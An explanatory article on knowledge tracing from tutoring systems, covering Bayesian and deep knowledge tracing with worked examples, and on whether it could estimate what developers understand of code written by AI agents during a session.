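# Using knowledge tracing from tutoring systems to estimate what users of AI agents understand

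## What knowledge tracing is, and why apply it to users of AI agents

Knowledge tracing is a family of methods for estimating what a learner knows from their sequence of past answers and predicting how they will do on the next question. Researchers developed it for tutoring software, which uses the estimate to choose what a student practises next. Its classic form, Bayesian knowledge tracing, dates from the mid-1990s and updates the probability that the student knows a skill after every answer. Deep knowledge tracing, which followed in 2015, feeds the whole answer history to a neural network.

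Knowledge tracing might also help people who work with AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to edit files, run programs and look things up over many steps, while a person directs and reviews its work. The person ends up with a product they did not make and may not understand. If software could estimate during the work which parts the person understood, as tutoring systems already do for students, it could show them where to slow down.

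### How a tutoring system works

VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes tutoring software as two loops. The outer loop runs once per problem and selects the next one. The inner loop runs once per step of the student's work on a problem and gives feedback and hints. It can also update the student model, the software's stored estimate of what the student can do, which the outer loop uses to select the next problem.

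In *Modeling Student Knowledge* (2000), Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto describe two systems that their group at Carnegie Mellon University built, one for Lisp programming and one for high-school algebra. In a typical algebra lesson, the student reads a problem about vertical motion and fills in a worksheet, where each entry is a step. The student names the relevant quantities, gives their units, writes a formula for each, answers the questions row by row and graphs the function.

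The tutor includes a program that can solve the worksheet's problems in the ways students solve them. The program consists of small rules. One is roughly "if the goal is to solve for x and the equation has the form ax = b, divide both sides by a." When the student makes an entry, the tutor works out what each applicable rule would produce. It accepts the entry if it matches one of these results and flags it if it doesn't. The tutor makes little attempt to diagnose the misconception behind a wrong entry, and it gives advice only when the student asks. The advice comes in three levels: a reminder of the current goal, a general description of how to reach it, and finally the exact action to take.

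Corbett and colleagues call this step-by-step checking *model tracing*, because it follows the student's path through one problem. Knowledge tracing uses the same rules to follow the student across problems. For every rule, the tutor keeps a probability that the student has learned it, and revises that probability each time the student has a chance to use the rule. An on-screen "skill meter" shows the probabilities as shaded bars. The tutor keeps giving the student problems from a section of the course until the probability for every rule in that section reaches 0.95.

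Older courses that required mastery before a student could move on alternated between study and tests. These tutors use the student's practice as the assessment, so the student can move on without a separate test. This makes the method attractive outside the classroom, since few people would agree to take an exam in the middle of a job.

The group reported that students finished their exercises in as little as a third of the time that conventional problem-solving environments required, and scored as much as a letter grade higher on later tests. By the 1999–2000 school year, about 150 American schools were using the mathematics courses. A 2013 review by the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, found mixed effects on high-school mathematics. Neither the group's figures nor the review isolates the effect of knowledge tracing, because both evaluate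 a package that also includes feedback, hints and, in the schools, a whole curriculum.

### The basic terms

A *knowledge component* is a unit of knowledge, such as a rule, skill or fact, that the model tracks separately. Dividing both sides of an equation by *a* is one knowledge component, and writing a formula for a quantity described in words is another.

Whether a student has learned a given component is a *hidden state*, meaning that it cannot be observed directly and the model has to infer it from what the student does. In the Carnegie Mellon tutors, this state has only two values, learned and unlearned. One answer is not enough to determine which applies, because a student may guess right without having learned the component or slip despite having learned it. A run of answers can push the probability that the student has learned it close to 0 or 1.

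An *opportunity* is a step at which the student needs a particular component, so the student's action there is evidence of whether they know it. A single worksheet may offer several opportunities for one component and none for another. Tracing models usually count only the first attempt at each opportunity and score a request for a hint as an error, because feedback and hints can help the student get later attempts right. Once the tutor has flagged an entry as wrong, the student can simply try the alternatives. Once the student has read the last hint, which spells out the action, a correct entry shows only that the student can copy. This convention marks students wrong when they know the rule but ask for a hint out of caution, but it limits the record to what students did unaided.

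### A session with an agent

A developer might spend four hours supervising an agent that moves a company's billing service to a new payment provider. The agent reads the existing code, replaces the calls to the old provider, writes and runs tests, and fixes what fails. It sometimes asks the developer to approve a change or let it run a command. The developer reads some changes closely, skims others, answers questions and redirects the agent when needed. This kind of work is called an *agentic session*, and it is becoming an ordinary way to make software. According to *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), developers increasingly review, refine and orchestrate what agents produce instead of writing it themselves.

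One thing to understand about the new billing service is what happens when a payment request times out. The service has asked the provider to charge a card and received no reply within the time limit, so the charge may or may not have gone through. Sending a new request could charge the customer twice, while recording a failure could lead the company to cancel an order the customer has paid for. A common remedy is to attach a unique key to the request so that the provider can recognise a repeat and not charge again. The agent might decide how to handle this in the second hour, in a few dozen lines among thousands.

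An estimate of whether the developer has understood those lines would be useful for three reasons. First, the developer may need to catch the agent's errors. Suppose the agent generates a new key for every retry, which defeats the key's purpose. The tests may still pass if they simulate a provider that always replies. A developer who knows what the key is for might notice the error, but one who doesn't will probably approve the change. Second, the developer may have to take over, either because the agent gets stuck or because customers report double charges and the agent's explanation doesn't help. Third, the developer is answerable for the changes they approve, and their approval doesn't show whether they understood those changes.

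For all of these, the estimate has to be made during the session. A test the following week might measure the developer's understanding more accurately, but by then the service would already be charging customers.

When an AI agent succeeds at a task, a person can now receive in one afternoon what would have taken a skilled colleague several times as long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the evaluation organisation METR, finds that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR expresses what an agent can do as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the agent succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this figure measures the difficulty of a task, not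 how long an agent can run unattended, and agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, which it added in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An agent still fails about half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work.

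### Cognitive debt

Software developers use the term "cognitive debt" for the loss of understanding that can occur when agents write their code. The term was already gaining currency when Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, took it up in February 2026. Storey (2026) explains that technical debt, the accumulated result of hasty design, is in the code, while cognitive debt is in the developers' minds. Even when an agent's code is readable, the people in charge of it may have lost track of what it is for, how it carries out their intentions and how to change it. The idea draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who held that a program is a theory in the minds of the people who build it, and therefore more than its source code.

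Storey gives the example of a student team in an entrepreneurship course that, by the seventh or eighth week, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when questioned further, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were meant to fit together. This is only one team, but working programmers recognised the description. Willison (2026), an experienced developer who had been using prompts to generate whole features without reviewing the code, reported getting lost in his own projects and no longer being able to decide confidently what to do next.

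Some readers objected that cognitive debt is just poor engineering, which clear specifications, careful review and thorough testing would prevent. Storey (2026), in *cognitive debt revisited*, agrees in principle but replies that the incentives have changed. AI makes it easy to produce structure, so the structure can grow faster than the team's understanding unless the team deliberately limits it. Experiments are needed to measure how much understanding agent users lose, because anecdotes cannot establish this.

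Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, treats cognitive debt as something a team builds up over time, which is broader than anything a tutoring system measures, and points out that no single member ever needed to understand a whole system. A tracing model would follow one person through one session. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines the debt in a way that fits this smaller scale, as the gap between the understanding available to "an individual or team" and the understanding that their present or future work requires. By that definition, the developer in the billing case has a debt if they will have to maintain the timeout handling and cannot say what it does.

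Storey suggests that a team might require at least one human to understand each AI-generated change fully before it ships. The team would then need a way to check that someone does, and Storey lists measuring cognitive debt among the open research questions. Warning signs such as a reluctance to touch the code, or a dependence on one or two people who know it, tend to appear late and describe the group. But in one sign from the March paper, a developer makes a change and gets a different result from the one they expected. This is a particular person's wrong prediction about a particular part of the system, and a tutor could score it in the same way as a wrong entry in a worksheet.

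### The argument for borrowing, in five premises

A developer's understanding, like a student's, matters but can't be observed directly, and the developer's actions throughout a session may reveal it. Knowledge tracing turns a student's actions into a running estimate of what the student understands, so it might do the same for a developer using an AI agent. For that to work, five things have to be true. The first four affect whether the estimate would be accurate, and the last affects whether it would be useful.

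1. What there is to understand divides into units that a model can track. The authors of an algebra tutor write down the rules before any student arrives. For the billing service, somebody or something would have to produce a comparable list, with the timeout behaviour as one entry, for a system that the agent is still building.

2. The user keeps producing evidence that a model can score and that is the user's own. A worksheet yields a right or wrong entry every few moments. A developer approves changes, edits code, asks questions and types instructions, and some of these acts would have to count as opportunities in the tutoring sense. "The user's own" means that the act reflects what the developer knows, and does not merely repeat what the agent has just told them. Tutors score hints as errors to secure the same thing.

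3. The model can describe how understanding changes. In the tutors of Corbett and colleagues a rule may pass from unlearned to learned at any opportunity, and it never passes back. Over four hours a developer may learn how the service handles a timeout and later forget it, or the agent may rewrite the handling after the developer has understood it.

4. There is data to fit the estimate, and an outside test to check it. The Carnegie Mellon group set the numbers in its model by fitting them to the records of students who had already worked through the curriculum, and could compare the tutor's verdicts with separate tests. The counterpart would be records from many sessions with agents, together with some independent measure of what each user understood, such as asking the developer afterwards to predict what the service will do when the provider fails to reply.

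5. Acting on the estimate serves the person and the task. A tutor acts by choosing the next problem, and the student is there to learn. The developer is there to move a billing service. Software that found a low probability for the timeout behaviour could explain it, put a question to the developer or hold back the change, and all of these take time and attention from the work. The premise is that the developer and the billing service come out better for the interruption.

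## Bayesian knowledge tracing

The Carnegie Mellon tutor computes the probabilities in its skill meter with Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), a short calculation it repeats after every answer. *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994) presented BKT as a model of how students acquire procedural knowledge. Corbett and colleagues call it a variation on a scheme the psychologist Richard Atkinson described in 1972. They took from Atkinson the assumption that a student practising a rule is equally likely to learn it whether or not they apply it correctly.

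BKT is a *hidden Markov model* with two states, learned and unlearned, and two kinds of observation, right and wrong answers. "Markov" means that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current state, not on how long the student has been in it. A tutor runs a separate model for each knowledge component.

### The four parameters and the update

Each component has four parameters:

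- *Initial knowledge*, L: the probability that the student already knows the component at the first opportunity.
- *Learning*, T: the probability that a student who doesn't know the component learns it at any one opportunity.
- *Guess*, G: the probability of a right answer from a student who doesn't know it.
- *Slip*, S: the probability of a wrong answer from a student who does.

The guess and slip parameters capture more than luck and carelessness. Beck and Chang (2007) point out in *Identifiability* that these parameters also reflect the baseline success rate of multiple-choice questions, partial knowledge, weaker versions of the correct rule, and errors by a speech recogniser that scores a child's reading.

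Let p be the current estimate that the student knows the component, which starts at L. A right answer can come about in two ways. Either the student knows the component and doesn't slip, which has probability p(1 − S), or the student doesn't know it and guesses, which has probability (1 − p)G. By Bayes' rule, the revised estimate q is the first probability as a share of the two together:

After a right answer: q = p(1 − S) / ( p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G )

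A wrong answer is either a slip or an honest failure, so the same reasoning gives:

After a wrong answer: q = pS / ( pS + (1 − p)(1 − G) )

The tutor then allows for the possibility that the student learned the component at this opportunity. A student who didn't know it has a chance T of knowing it now:

Learning step: new p = q + (1 − q)T

From the new estimate the tutor can also predict the next answer:

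Chance that the next answer is right = p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G

The effect of an answer is easier to see in odds, the probability that the student knows the component divided by the probability that they don't. A right answer multiplies the odds by (1 − S)/G, and a wrong answer multiplies them by S/(1 − G). Each factor is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the answer if the student knows the component divided by its probability if they don't. A ratio of 1 means that the answer carries no information. Both ratios depend only on the guess and slip parameters, so these determine how much the tutor can conclude from an answer.

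### A worked example

Suppose the model's parameters for the algebra rule of dividing both sides of an equation by *a* are 0.3 for initial knowledge, 0.1 for learning, 0.2 for guess and 0.1 for slip. A student answers the first two questions on this rule right, the third wrong and the fourth right.

Before the first answer, the estimate is 0.3. The probability that the student knows the rule and answers correctly is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that they don't know it and guess correctly is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The right answer raises the estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 0.659. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.341, which brings the estimate to 0.693. The same two steps apply to each of the other three answers.

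| Answer | Estimate before | Knows it and gives this answer | Doesn't know it and gives this answer | After Bayes' rule | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.300 | 0.300 × 0.9 = 0.270 | 0.700 × 0.2 = 0.140 | 0.659 | 0.693 |
| Right | 0.693 | 0.693 × 0.9 = 0.623 | 0.307 × 0.2 = 0.061 | 0.910 | 0.919 |
| Wrong | 0.919 | 0.919 × 0.1 = 0.092 | 0.081 × 0.8 = 0.065 | 0.587 | 0.629 |
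| Right | 0.629 | 0.629 × 0.9 = 0.566 | 0.371 × 0.2 = 0.074 | 0.884 | 0.896 |

The estimate starts at 0.30 and moves to 0.69, 0.92, 0.63 and then 0.90. The one wrong answer lowers it from 0.92 to 0.63. With these parameters, a right answer multiplies the odds by 4.5 and a wrong answer divides them by 8, so a wrong answer outweighs one right answer but not two.

After the fourth answer, the model predicts a 0.83 chance that the next one is right, which is lower than the estimated chance that the student knows the rule. The prediction can never exceed 0.9, because a student who knows the rule still slips one time in ten.

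The estimate also has a floor above zero, because the learning step treats every opportunity, including a failed one, as a chance to learn. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013) derives the value the estimate would approach after an endless run of wrong answers, which is 0.11 for these parameters. The paper also gives limits outside which the model gives unreasonable results. For instance, if the guess and slip probabilities add up to more than 1, right answers lower the estimate and wrong answers raise it.

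### The mastery threshold

The student in the example is at 0.90, so a tutor with the usual threshold of 0.95 would set another problem. A right answer would raise the estimate to 0.98 and end practice on this rule, while a wrong one would lower it to 0.57. A student who made no mistakes would have finished after three answers. The same is true under a much simpler method, which Zhang and MacLellan (2021) call the Streak model in *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students*. It declares a skill mastered after a set number of right answers in a row, three by default. In BKT, the number of answers needed depends instead on how easy the component is to guess and how often people slip.

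If the parameters are correct, one in twenty students exactly at the 0.95 threshold hasn't learned the rule. A student exactly at the threshold on all 20 rules of a section would, on average, lack one of them. A higher threshold would reduce these cases but require more practice from everyone, including students who already know the material. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how harmful it is to stop practice too early compared with continuing it too long, and a different use of the estimate could call for a different threshold.

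Mastery in this sense is a conclusion within the model, or what Corbett and colleagues call a "hypothetical knowledge state".

### Fitting the parameters

The tutor needs the four parameters before the student's first answer, so developers fit them to the records of earlier students.

The usual method is to find the parameters that make those records most probable. The probability of one student's record is the product of the probabilities the model gave, in turn, to each of the student's actual answers. In the worked example, these were 0.41, 0.68, 0.16 and 0.64, which multiply to about 0.028. Fitting software computes this figure for every student, multiplies the results and adjusts the parameters until the product is as large as possible.

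One student's record is far too short to estimate the model's parameters. If the guess probability were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the same four answers would have a probability of 0.064, more than twice as high, but four answers are not enough evidence that half of all students who don't know the rule will guess the right answer. The patterns that distinguish a high guess probability from high initial knowledge appear only across many students.

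The standard procedure for the search is *expectation-maximisation*. It starts from rough parameter values and uses them to calculate the probability that each student knew the component at each opportunity. It then recalculates the parameters from those probabilities. The slip rate, for example, becomes the share of errors among the answers of students who probably knew the component. It repeats these two steps until the values settle.

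This yields a single best value for each parameter, with no indication of how far off it could be. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that produces a range of plausible values for each parameter. The package starts with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what the researcher expects before seeing the data, and updates it with the students' records. Uncertainty about the parameters carries over into the estimate of what a particular student knows.

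Pradhan and colleagues tried the package on simulated data, where the correct values are known. They generated answers from 100 students to 30 problems on one skill and kept 80% of the answers, or 2,400.

| Parameter | True value | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | 0.40 | 0.452 | 0.055 |
| Learning | 0.04 | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| Forgetting | 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
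| Guess | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.011 |
| Slip | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.006 |

Most of the estimates were close, but the estimate for forgetting was more than double the true value. This was an easy case because the simulated students, unlike real ones, learned exactly as the model assumes.

### Forgetting, individual differences and context

Researchers have relaxed most of the original simplifications. The easiest to relax is the one that students never forget. A fifth parameter, F, gives the probability that a student who knows the component loses it between one opportunity and the next, and the learning step becomes:

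New p = q(1 − F) + (1 − q)T

Pradhan and colleagues note that on several datasets, adding forgetting narrows the gap in accuracy between BKT and deep learning models. It can also make the mastery threshold of 0.95 unreachable. Even if the tutor were certain after an answer that the student knew the component, the next estimate would be only 1 − F, so no student could reach the threshold if forgetting were above 0.05 and the learning rate below 0.95. Forgetting in this version happens per opportunity, so ten seconds between two answers have the same effect as ten days unless the developer adds elapsed time to the model.

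Standard BKT also uses the same parameters for every student. The Carnegie Mellon tutors adjusted them with four weights per student, one for each type of parameter. The tutor converted a parameter to odds, multiplied the odds by the student's weight and converted the result back. For a student with a learning weight of 2, a learning rate of 0.1 became odds of 0.11, which doubled to 0.22 and converted back to a rate of 0.18. Each section of the course opened with a small fixed set of required problems, and the tutor re-estimated the weights from the student's total errors on them.

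Newer versions fit the differences between students or groups directly. In the hierarchical form that Pradhan and colleagues provide, each student or group has its own parameters, but the model pulls them towards the population's values, more strongly when the data show little variation between groups. This prevents a handful of answers from producing an extreme result. But individual adjustment doesn't always help. Setting each student's initial knowledge from their earlier performance improved predictions considerably on some datasets and made them much worse on another.

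Treating everyone alike disadvantages slower learners. Zhang and MacLellan cite 2019 simulations by Shayan Doroudi and Emma Brunskill in which the model classified almost all students as having mastered the skill, but lower-performing students still tended to score worse on a final test.

The third extension lets the guess and slip probabilities, G and S, vary from answer to answer. Baker, Corbett and Aleven (2008), in *More Accurate Student Modeling through Contextual Estimation of Slip and Guess Probabilities*, estimated them from the circumstances of each action, whereas the standard model fixes one value of each per component. The update equations stay the same. If the circumstances of the first answer in the worked example had suggested a guess probability of 0.5, the answer would have multiplied the odds by 1.8 instead of 4.5, and the estimate would have risen to 0.49 instead of 0.69.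 In later tests, the approach improved predictions on some datasets and worsened them on others. The idea is still useful wherever the same action can mean different things. For example, a right answer after two seconds can be given a different weight from one after a minute's work.

### The identifiability dispute

Beck and Chang argued in 2007 that performance data can't establish the facts about students that BKT's parameters are named after, because very different parameter values can fit the data equally well. They gave three sets of values for a single skill, all with a learning rate of 0.1 and a slip rate of 0.05. The table below shows their initial knowledge and guess values, along with predictions calculated from the BKT equations.

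| Set | Initial knowledge | Guess | First answer right | Second right, after a right answer | Second right, after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.00 | 53% | 95% | 15% |
| B | 0.36 | 0.30 | 53% | 74% | 39% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.53 | 53% | 58% | 57% |

Averaged over a class, all three sets predict the same share of right answers at every opportunity. But under set A more than half the students know the skill at the start, and under set C almost none do. This difference affects how much practice a tutor would give. By Beck and Chang's count, the average student needs 24 opportunities to reach mastery under set A and 32 under set C. (The equations give 21 and 29, the same gap.) Beck and Chang called this a problem of *identifiability*, which is whether data can single out one set of parameter values as correct.

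Van de Sande later showed why different parameters can give the same predictions. In the class average, guess (G) and initial knowledge (L) appear only in the product (1 − S − G)(1 − L), so raising one and lowering the other can leave the curve unchanged. The average therefore depends on only three adjustable quantities, while the model has four parameters. Researchers who fit BKT to average success rates, as Corbett and Anderson originally did, can't determine all four.

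A tutor has each student's answers in order, not just the averages, and the three sets give different predictions for those sequences, as the last two columns of the table show. Under set A, students who don't know the skill never guess correctly, so a right answer proves that the student knows it, and the next answer will almost certainly be right too. Under set C, the first answer barely helps predict the second. With enough individual records, a researcher could check how often one right answer follows another and rule out at least two of the sets.

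Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, used an existing result about hidden Markov models to show that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions on its parameters. Van de Sande had already reached the same conclusion for the full model by a different method, provided that the records contain both right and wrong answers. Beck and Chang were therefore mistaken on the narrow question of whether BKT is identifiable. Their example shows a limit of class averages that does not apply to individual answer sequences.

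Beck and Chang's experiment used records from 360 children, mostly aged six to eight, who read about 1.95 million words aloud to a computer tutor that scored them by speech recognition. They treated each of 3,532 distinct words as a skill and fitted BKT by expectation-maximisation, once in the ordinary way and once with priors that favoured plausible values. The prior for initial knowledge, for example, was equivalent to having already seen nine children who knew the word and six who didn't.

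Without priors, the fitted model implied that a child would need 302 opportunities to master "bought", 5,306 for "Rome" and 22,313 for "twist". With priors, the figures were 24, 16 and 15. About a quarter of all the words had similarly tiny learning rates without priors, and none did with them. Yet the two versions predicted new answers almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.614 and 0.620. AUC measures how well predictions separate right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their predictions alone would therefore give little reason to reject the model without priors.

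Doroudi and Brunskill call this kind of failure, in which the best-fitting parameters contradict their intended meaning, *semantic model degeneracy*. They showed that it can arise when students don't learn the way BKT assumes. Fitting software always returns the values that best reproduce the students' answers, but if the model is wrong about learning, those values may not describe anything in the student. This also qualifies Beck and Chang's claim that more data can't help. More individual records will identify the parameters if students learn as BKT assumes, but otherwise they will only make the misleading values more precise.

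Two common defences are to restrict the parameters and to supply priors. The Carnegie Mellon code caps the guess value at 0.3, and StanBKT keeps both guess and slip below 0.5. These measures exclude absurd values, but a plausible value can still be wrong.

The problem extends beyond BKT. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, studied a model in which knowledge grows with practice and decays continuously at a separate rate for each topic. The method recovered the decay rates exactly when simulated students followed a schedule designed for the purpose, with rest periods and stretches of practice on one topic at a time. On large sets of ordinary learner records, the fitted "forgetting rates" had a rank correlation of 0.83 with topic difficulty. The correlation survived even when the researchers shuffled the order of the answers, which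 destroys any trace of forgetting. The parameter instead reflected how often students got each topic right. The difference was due to how the practice was arranged, and a larger dataset would not have fixed it.

### When someone has to guess the parameters

Doroudi and Brunskill's result concerns what a researcher can learn from enough data. A developer starting a new course has no data yet and has to choose the parameter values by judgement, which Zhang and MacLellan call "guesswork at best".

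The choice of values strongly affects the estimate. In the worked example, raising only the guess rate from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the estimate after the answers right, right, wrong, right from 0.90 to 0.55, and a student with a perfect record needs six answers instead of three to pass 0.95. Zhang and MacLellan's own default values, chosen from experience, were 0.1 for initial knowledge, 0.05 for learning, 0.05 for guess and 0.02 for slip. With those values, two right answers are enough to pass 0.95. All three versions give a precise-looking probability after each answer, and nothing in the calculation shows that somebody made up the inputs.

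Zhang and MacLellan tried to get a better starting point from simulated students, which are programs that learn fraction arithmetic from examples and feedback. They fitted BKT to the programs' answers and compared the parameters with those from human students. The learning rates correlated at about 0.65. Guess and slip showed no notable correlation, which is a drawback because these two parameters determine how much each answer changes the estimate of a student's knowledge.

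When BKT's parameters are guesses, it is safer to use its estimates to rank components by how likely the person is to have learned them than to compare each estimate with a fixed threshold. Even the ranking can be wrong if correct answers are much easier to guess for some components than for others. A developer can also run the model with several plausible sets of parameter values and see whether the conclusion changes. If the estimate is 0.55 with one set and 0.90 with another, the person's answers so far aren't enough to tell whether they have learned the component.

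### What the model assumes

*Learning meets Assessment* (2018) lists several simplifications in standard BKT: all learners share the same parameters, individual questions have no parameters of their own, skills are independent, and nobody forgets. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* adds that experts have to label every problem with the components it requires. Other assumptions are built into the equations. The table lists them with the features of a tutoring system that make them reasonable or at least tolerable.

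| | What BKT assumes | What a tutoring system offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is a list of components, and each action belongs to a known one | Experts write the list and label the problems in advance |
| 2 | Each action is either right or wrong | The tutor can solve the problem itself and check the entry |
| 3 | A person either knows a component or doesn't | Authors divide the subject into small rules |
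| 4 | Knowing one component says nothing about another | Each component gets its own practice, so the tutor can do without the link |
| 5 | An answer depends only on whether the person knows the component now, with fixed rates of guess and slip | Questions are similar in form, and the tutor counts only unaided first attempts |
| 6 | Knowledge changes only at opportunities, at a constant rate and, in the standard model, only from unlearned to learned | Practice on a component is frequent and comes with feedback |
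| 7 | The component itself stays the same | The rules of algebra don't change during the course |
| 8 | The same parameters suit every learner | Students take the same course, and the tutor can adjust for individuals |
| 9 | The parameters are known beforehand | Earlier students have worked through the same problems |

A failure of the first assumption can go unnoticed for a long time. Zhang and MacLellan found that BKT was rating simulated students as having mastered a skill while their error rates were still high. Because of a programming mistake, whenever a student completed any step of a problem, the software updated every skill connected with that type of problem, so success at finding a numerator also counted as evidence about denominators. Workshops at a Carnegie Mellon summer school had used the same code for two years without anyone noticing the mistake.

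The fifth assumption lets the model multiply likelihood ratios, which can make its estimate much too confident. In the worked example, three right answers multiply the odds by 4.5 three times, or by about 91. But if the three problems look alike and a student gets them all right by copying the pattern of the first, the second and third answers add almost no evidence, and the odds should be multiplied by only about 4.5. If we ignore the learning steps, the model would estimate a 0.98 probability that the student knows the skill, when the evidence supports only 0.66.

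## Deep knowledge tracing and language models as tracers

BKT runs a separate model for each component, so a student's answers on one component never change the estimate for another. Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) removes that restriction by using one neural network for the whole course. The network uses all of the student's answers so far to predict how they would do on each exercise. *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) reported that DKT predicted answers far better than BKT. Later work has explained much of that gap and shown what a tutor gives up to get the remaining improvement.

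### How the network works

DKT uses a *recurrent neural network*, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. Researchers usually call this list the hidden state, but "memory" is a clearer name because the list is the network's summary of past answers, whereas the hidden state in BKT is the student's knowledge.

The software first turns each answer into a list of 2M numbers, where M is the number of exercises in the course. Each position in the list stands for one combination of exercise and outcome. The position for the student's answer holds a 1, and all the others hold 0. With two exercises, A and B, the four positions stand for "A right", "B right", "A wrong" and "B wrong". For courses with very many exercises, Piech and colleagues instead gave each combination a shorter list of random numbers. The software can label each answer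 by the exercise itself or by the skills the exercise requires.

The network then combines the new answer, x, with its memory of the earlier ones:

New memory = tanh(W × x + U × old memory + b)

W and U are tables of weights and b is a list of constants, all of which the network learns in training. The function tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. The network calculates its predictions from the new memory:

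Predictions = σ(V × new memory + c)

V and c are further weights and constants, and σ converts each result to a number between 0 and 1. The output is a list of M probabilities, one for each exercise. Each is the predicted chance that the student would answer that exercise correctly if it came next.

A toy network whose memory is a single number shows the effect. A right answer adds 0.8 for A or 0.5 for B before the squeezing, and a wrong answer subtracts the same amount. The network carries over 0.9 of its old memory. It predicts A by multiplying the memory by 2, and B by multiplying the memory by 1.5 and subtracting 0.5. The student answers A correctly and then B incorrectly.

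| | Memory | Predicted chance on A | Predicted chance on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| After A right | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| After B wrong | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The right answer on A raises the prediction for B, and the wrong answer on B lowers the prediction for A, neither of which can happen in BKT.

At each step, training compares only the prediction for the exercise the student attempted next with the student's result. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. In the example, the network gave B a 0.62 chance of a right answer and the student got it wrong, so the loss is −ln(0.38), or 0.97. A right answer would have given a loss of 0.48. The training software adds up the losses over all answers and students and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the total. The goal, as in fitting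 BKT, is to make the students' records as probable as possible.

Piech and colleagues tested a network with 200 *long short-term memory* units, each holding one number. Each unit has gates that control how much old content to keep, how much new content to add and how much to pass on, so it can hold a value over many steps. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, compare such a unit to the learned state in BKT, which also persists until something changes it. They estimate that the network has roughly 250,000 parameters for a course with 50 skills. Each unit has four sets of weights, and each set has one weight for each of the 100 inputs and 200 memory values. This makes 240,000 weights across the 200 units, and the connections to the 50 outputs add 10,000. BKT needs 200 parameters for the same course, four for each skill.

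DKT also doesn't need experts to sort exercises into components. Piech and colleagues simulated students answering 50 exercises that drew on five concepts, and gave the network only the exercise numbers and whether each answer was right. They measured how strongly a right answer on one exercise affected the prediction for another. Grouping the exercises by the strongest of these effects reproduced the five concepts exactly.

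This seems to help with the first premise, since nobody would have to write a list of components for the billing service. But the network still needs a position for every exercise and many people's answers to each one. Piech and colleagues considered DKT suitable for large online courses but not for a small classroom. According to *Live Knowledge Tracing* (2026), DKT needs retraining from scratch for each new dataset and performs poorly when it has few answers. That paper instead uses a model already trained on many other tables of data, which takes the available records as examples and needs no further training. The model still needs some records, and there are none for a question about how this particular service handles a timeout.

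### Where the advantage comes from

The main test used about 526,000 answers from 15,931 students on ASSISTments, an online tutor for school mathematics. Piech and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.86 for DKT and 0.67 for BKT. Predicting each exercise's average success rate gave 0.62. On 1.4 million answers from Khan Academy, a free learning site, the AUCs were 0.85, 0.68 and 0.63, respectively.

Khajah and colleagues ran plain BKT on the same ASSISTments data and got an AUC of 0.73. They suspected that the original figure, 0.67, was lower because of how AUC was calculated. AUC is the chance that a model gave a higher prediction to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Researchers can pool the answers on all skills, or calculate a separate AUC for each skill and average them. Predicting that some skills are easier than others raises a model's pooled AUC, even if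 the model can't tell one student from another. The published code for DKT pooled the answers, but 0.67 was close to BKT's score with separate AUCs, so the two models may have been scored differently. If so, nearly a third of the reported gap between them came from the scoring.

To explain the rest, Khajah and colleagues looked for regularities in students' answers that DKT can use and plain BKT can't. They proposed four:

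- *Recent answers matter more.* A student who was distracted on the last exercise is probably still distracted on this one. BKT treats each slip as independent of the one before.
- *The order of exercises matters.* Practising two skills alternately can lead to better performance than practising one and then the other. BKT separates the record by skill and so discards this order.
- *Skills are related.* Success on one skill can predict success on a similar one.
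- *Students differ in ability.* In the ASSISTments data, students' accuracy on the skills they had studied so far had a correlation of 0.39 with their accuracy on the next skill.

They then added three existing extensions to BKT. One allowed forgetting, another gave each student an overall ability that changed the guess and slip rates, and the third grouped exercises into skills automatically. Allowing forgetting alone raised the AUC on ASSISTments from 0.73 to 0.83, which accounts for about half of the original gap. The table compares DKT with BKT plus all three extensions on four datasets.

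| Dataset | Extended BKT | DKT |
|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| College engineering course | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Middle-school Spanish | 0.85 | 0.84 |

On average, extended BKT and DKT performed equally well. When Khajah and colleagues applied the grouping method to individual exercises instead of skill labels, extended BKT reached 0.90 on ASSISTments, but they expected that DKT might improve as much if it also used exercise labels.

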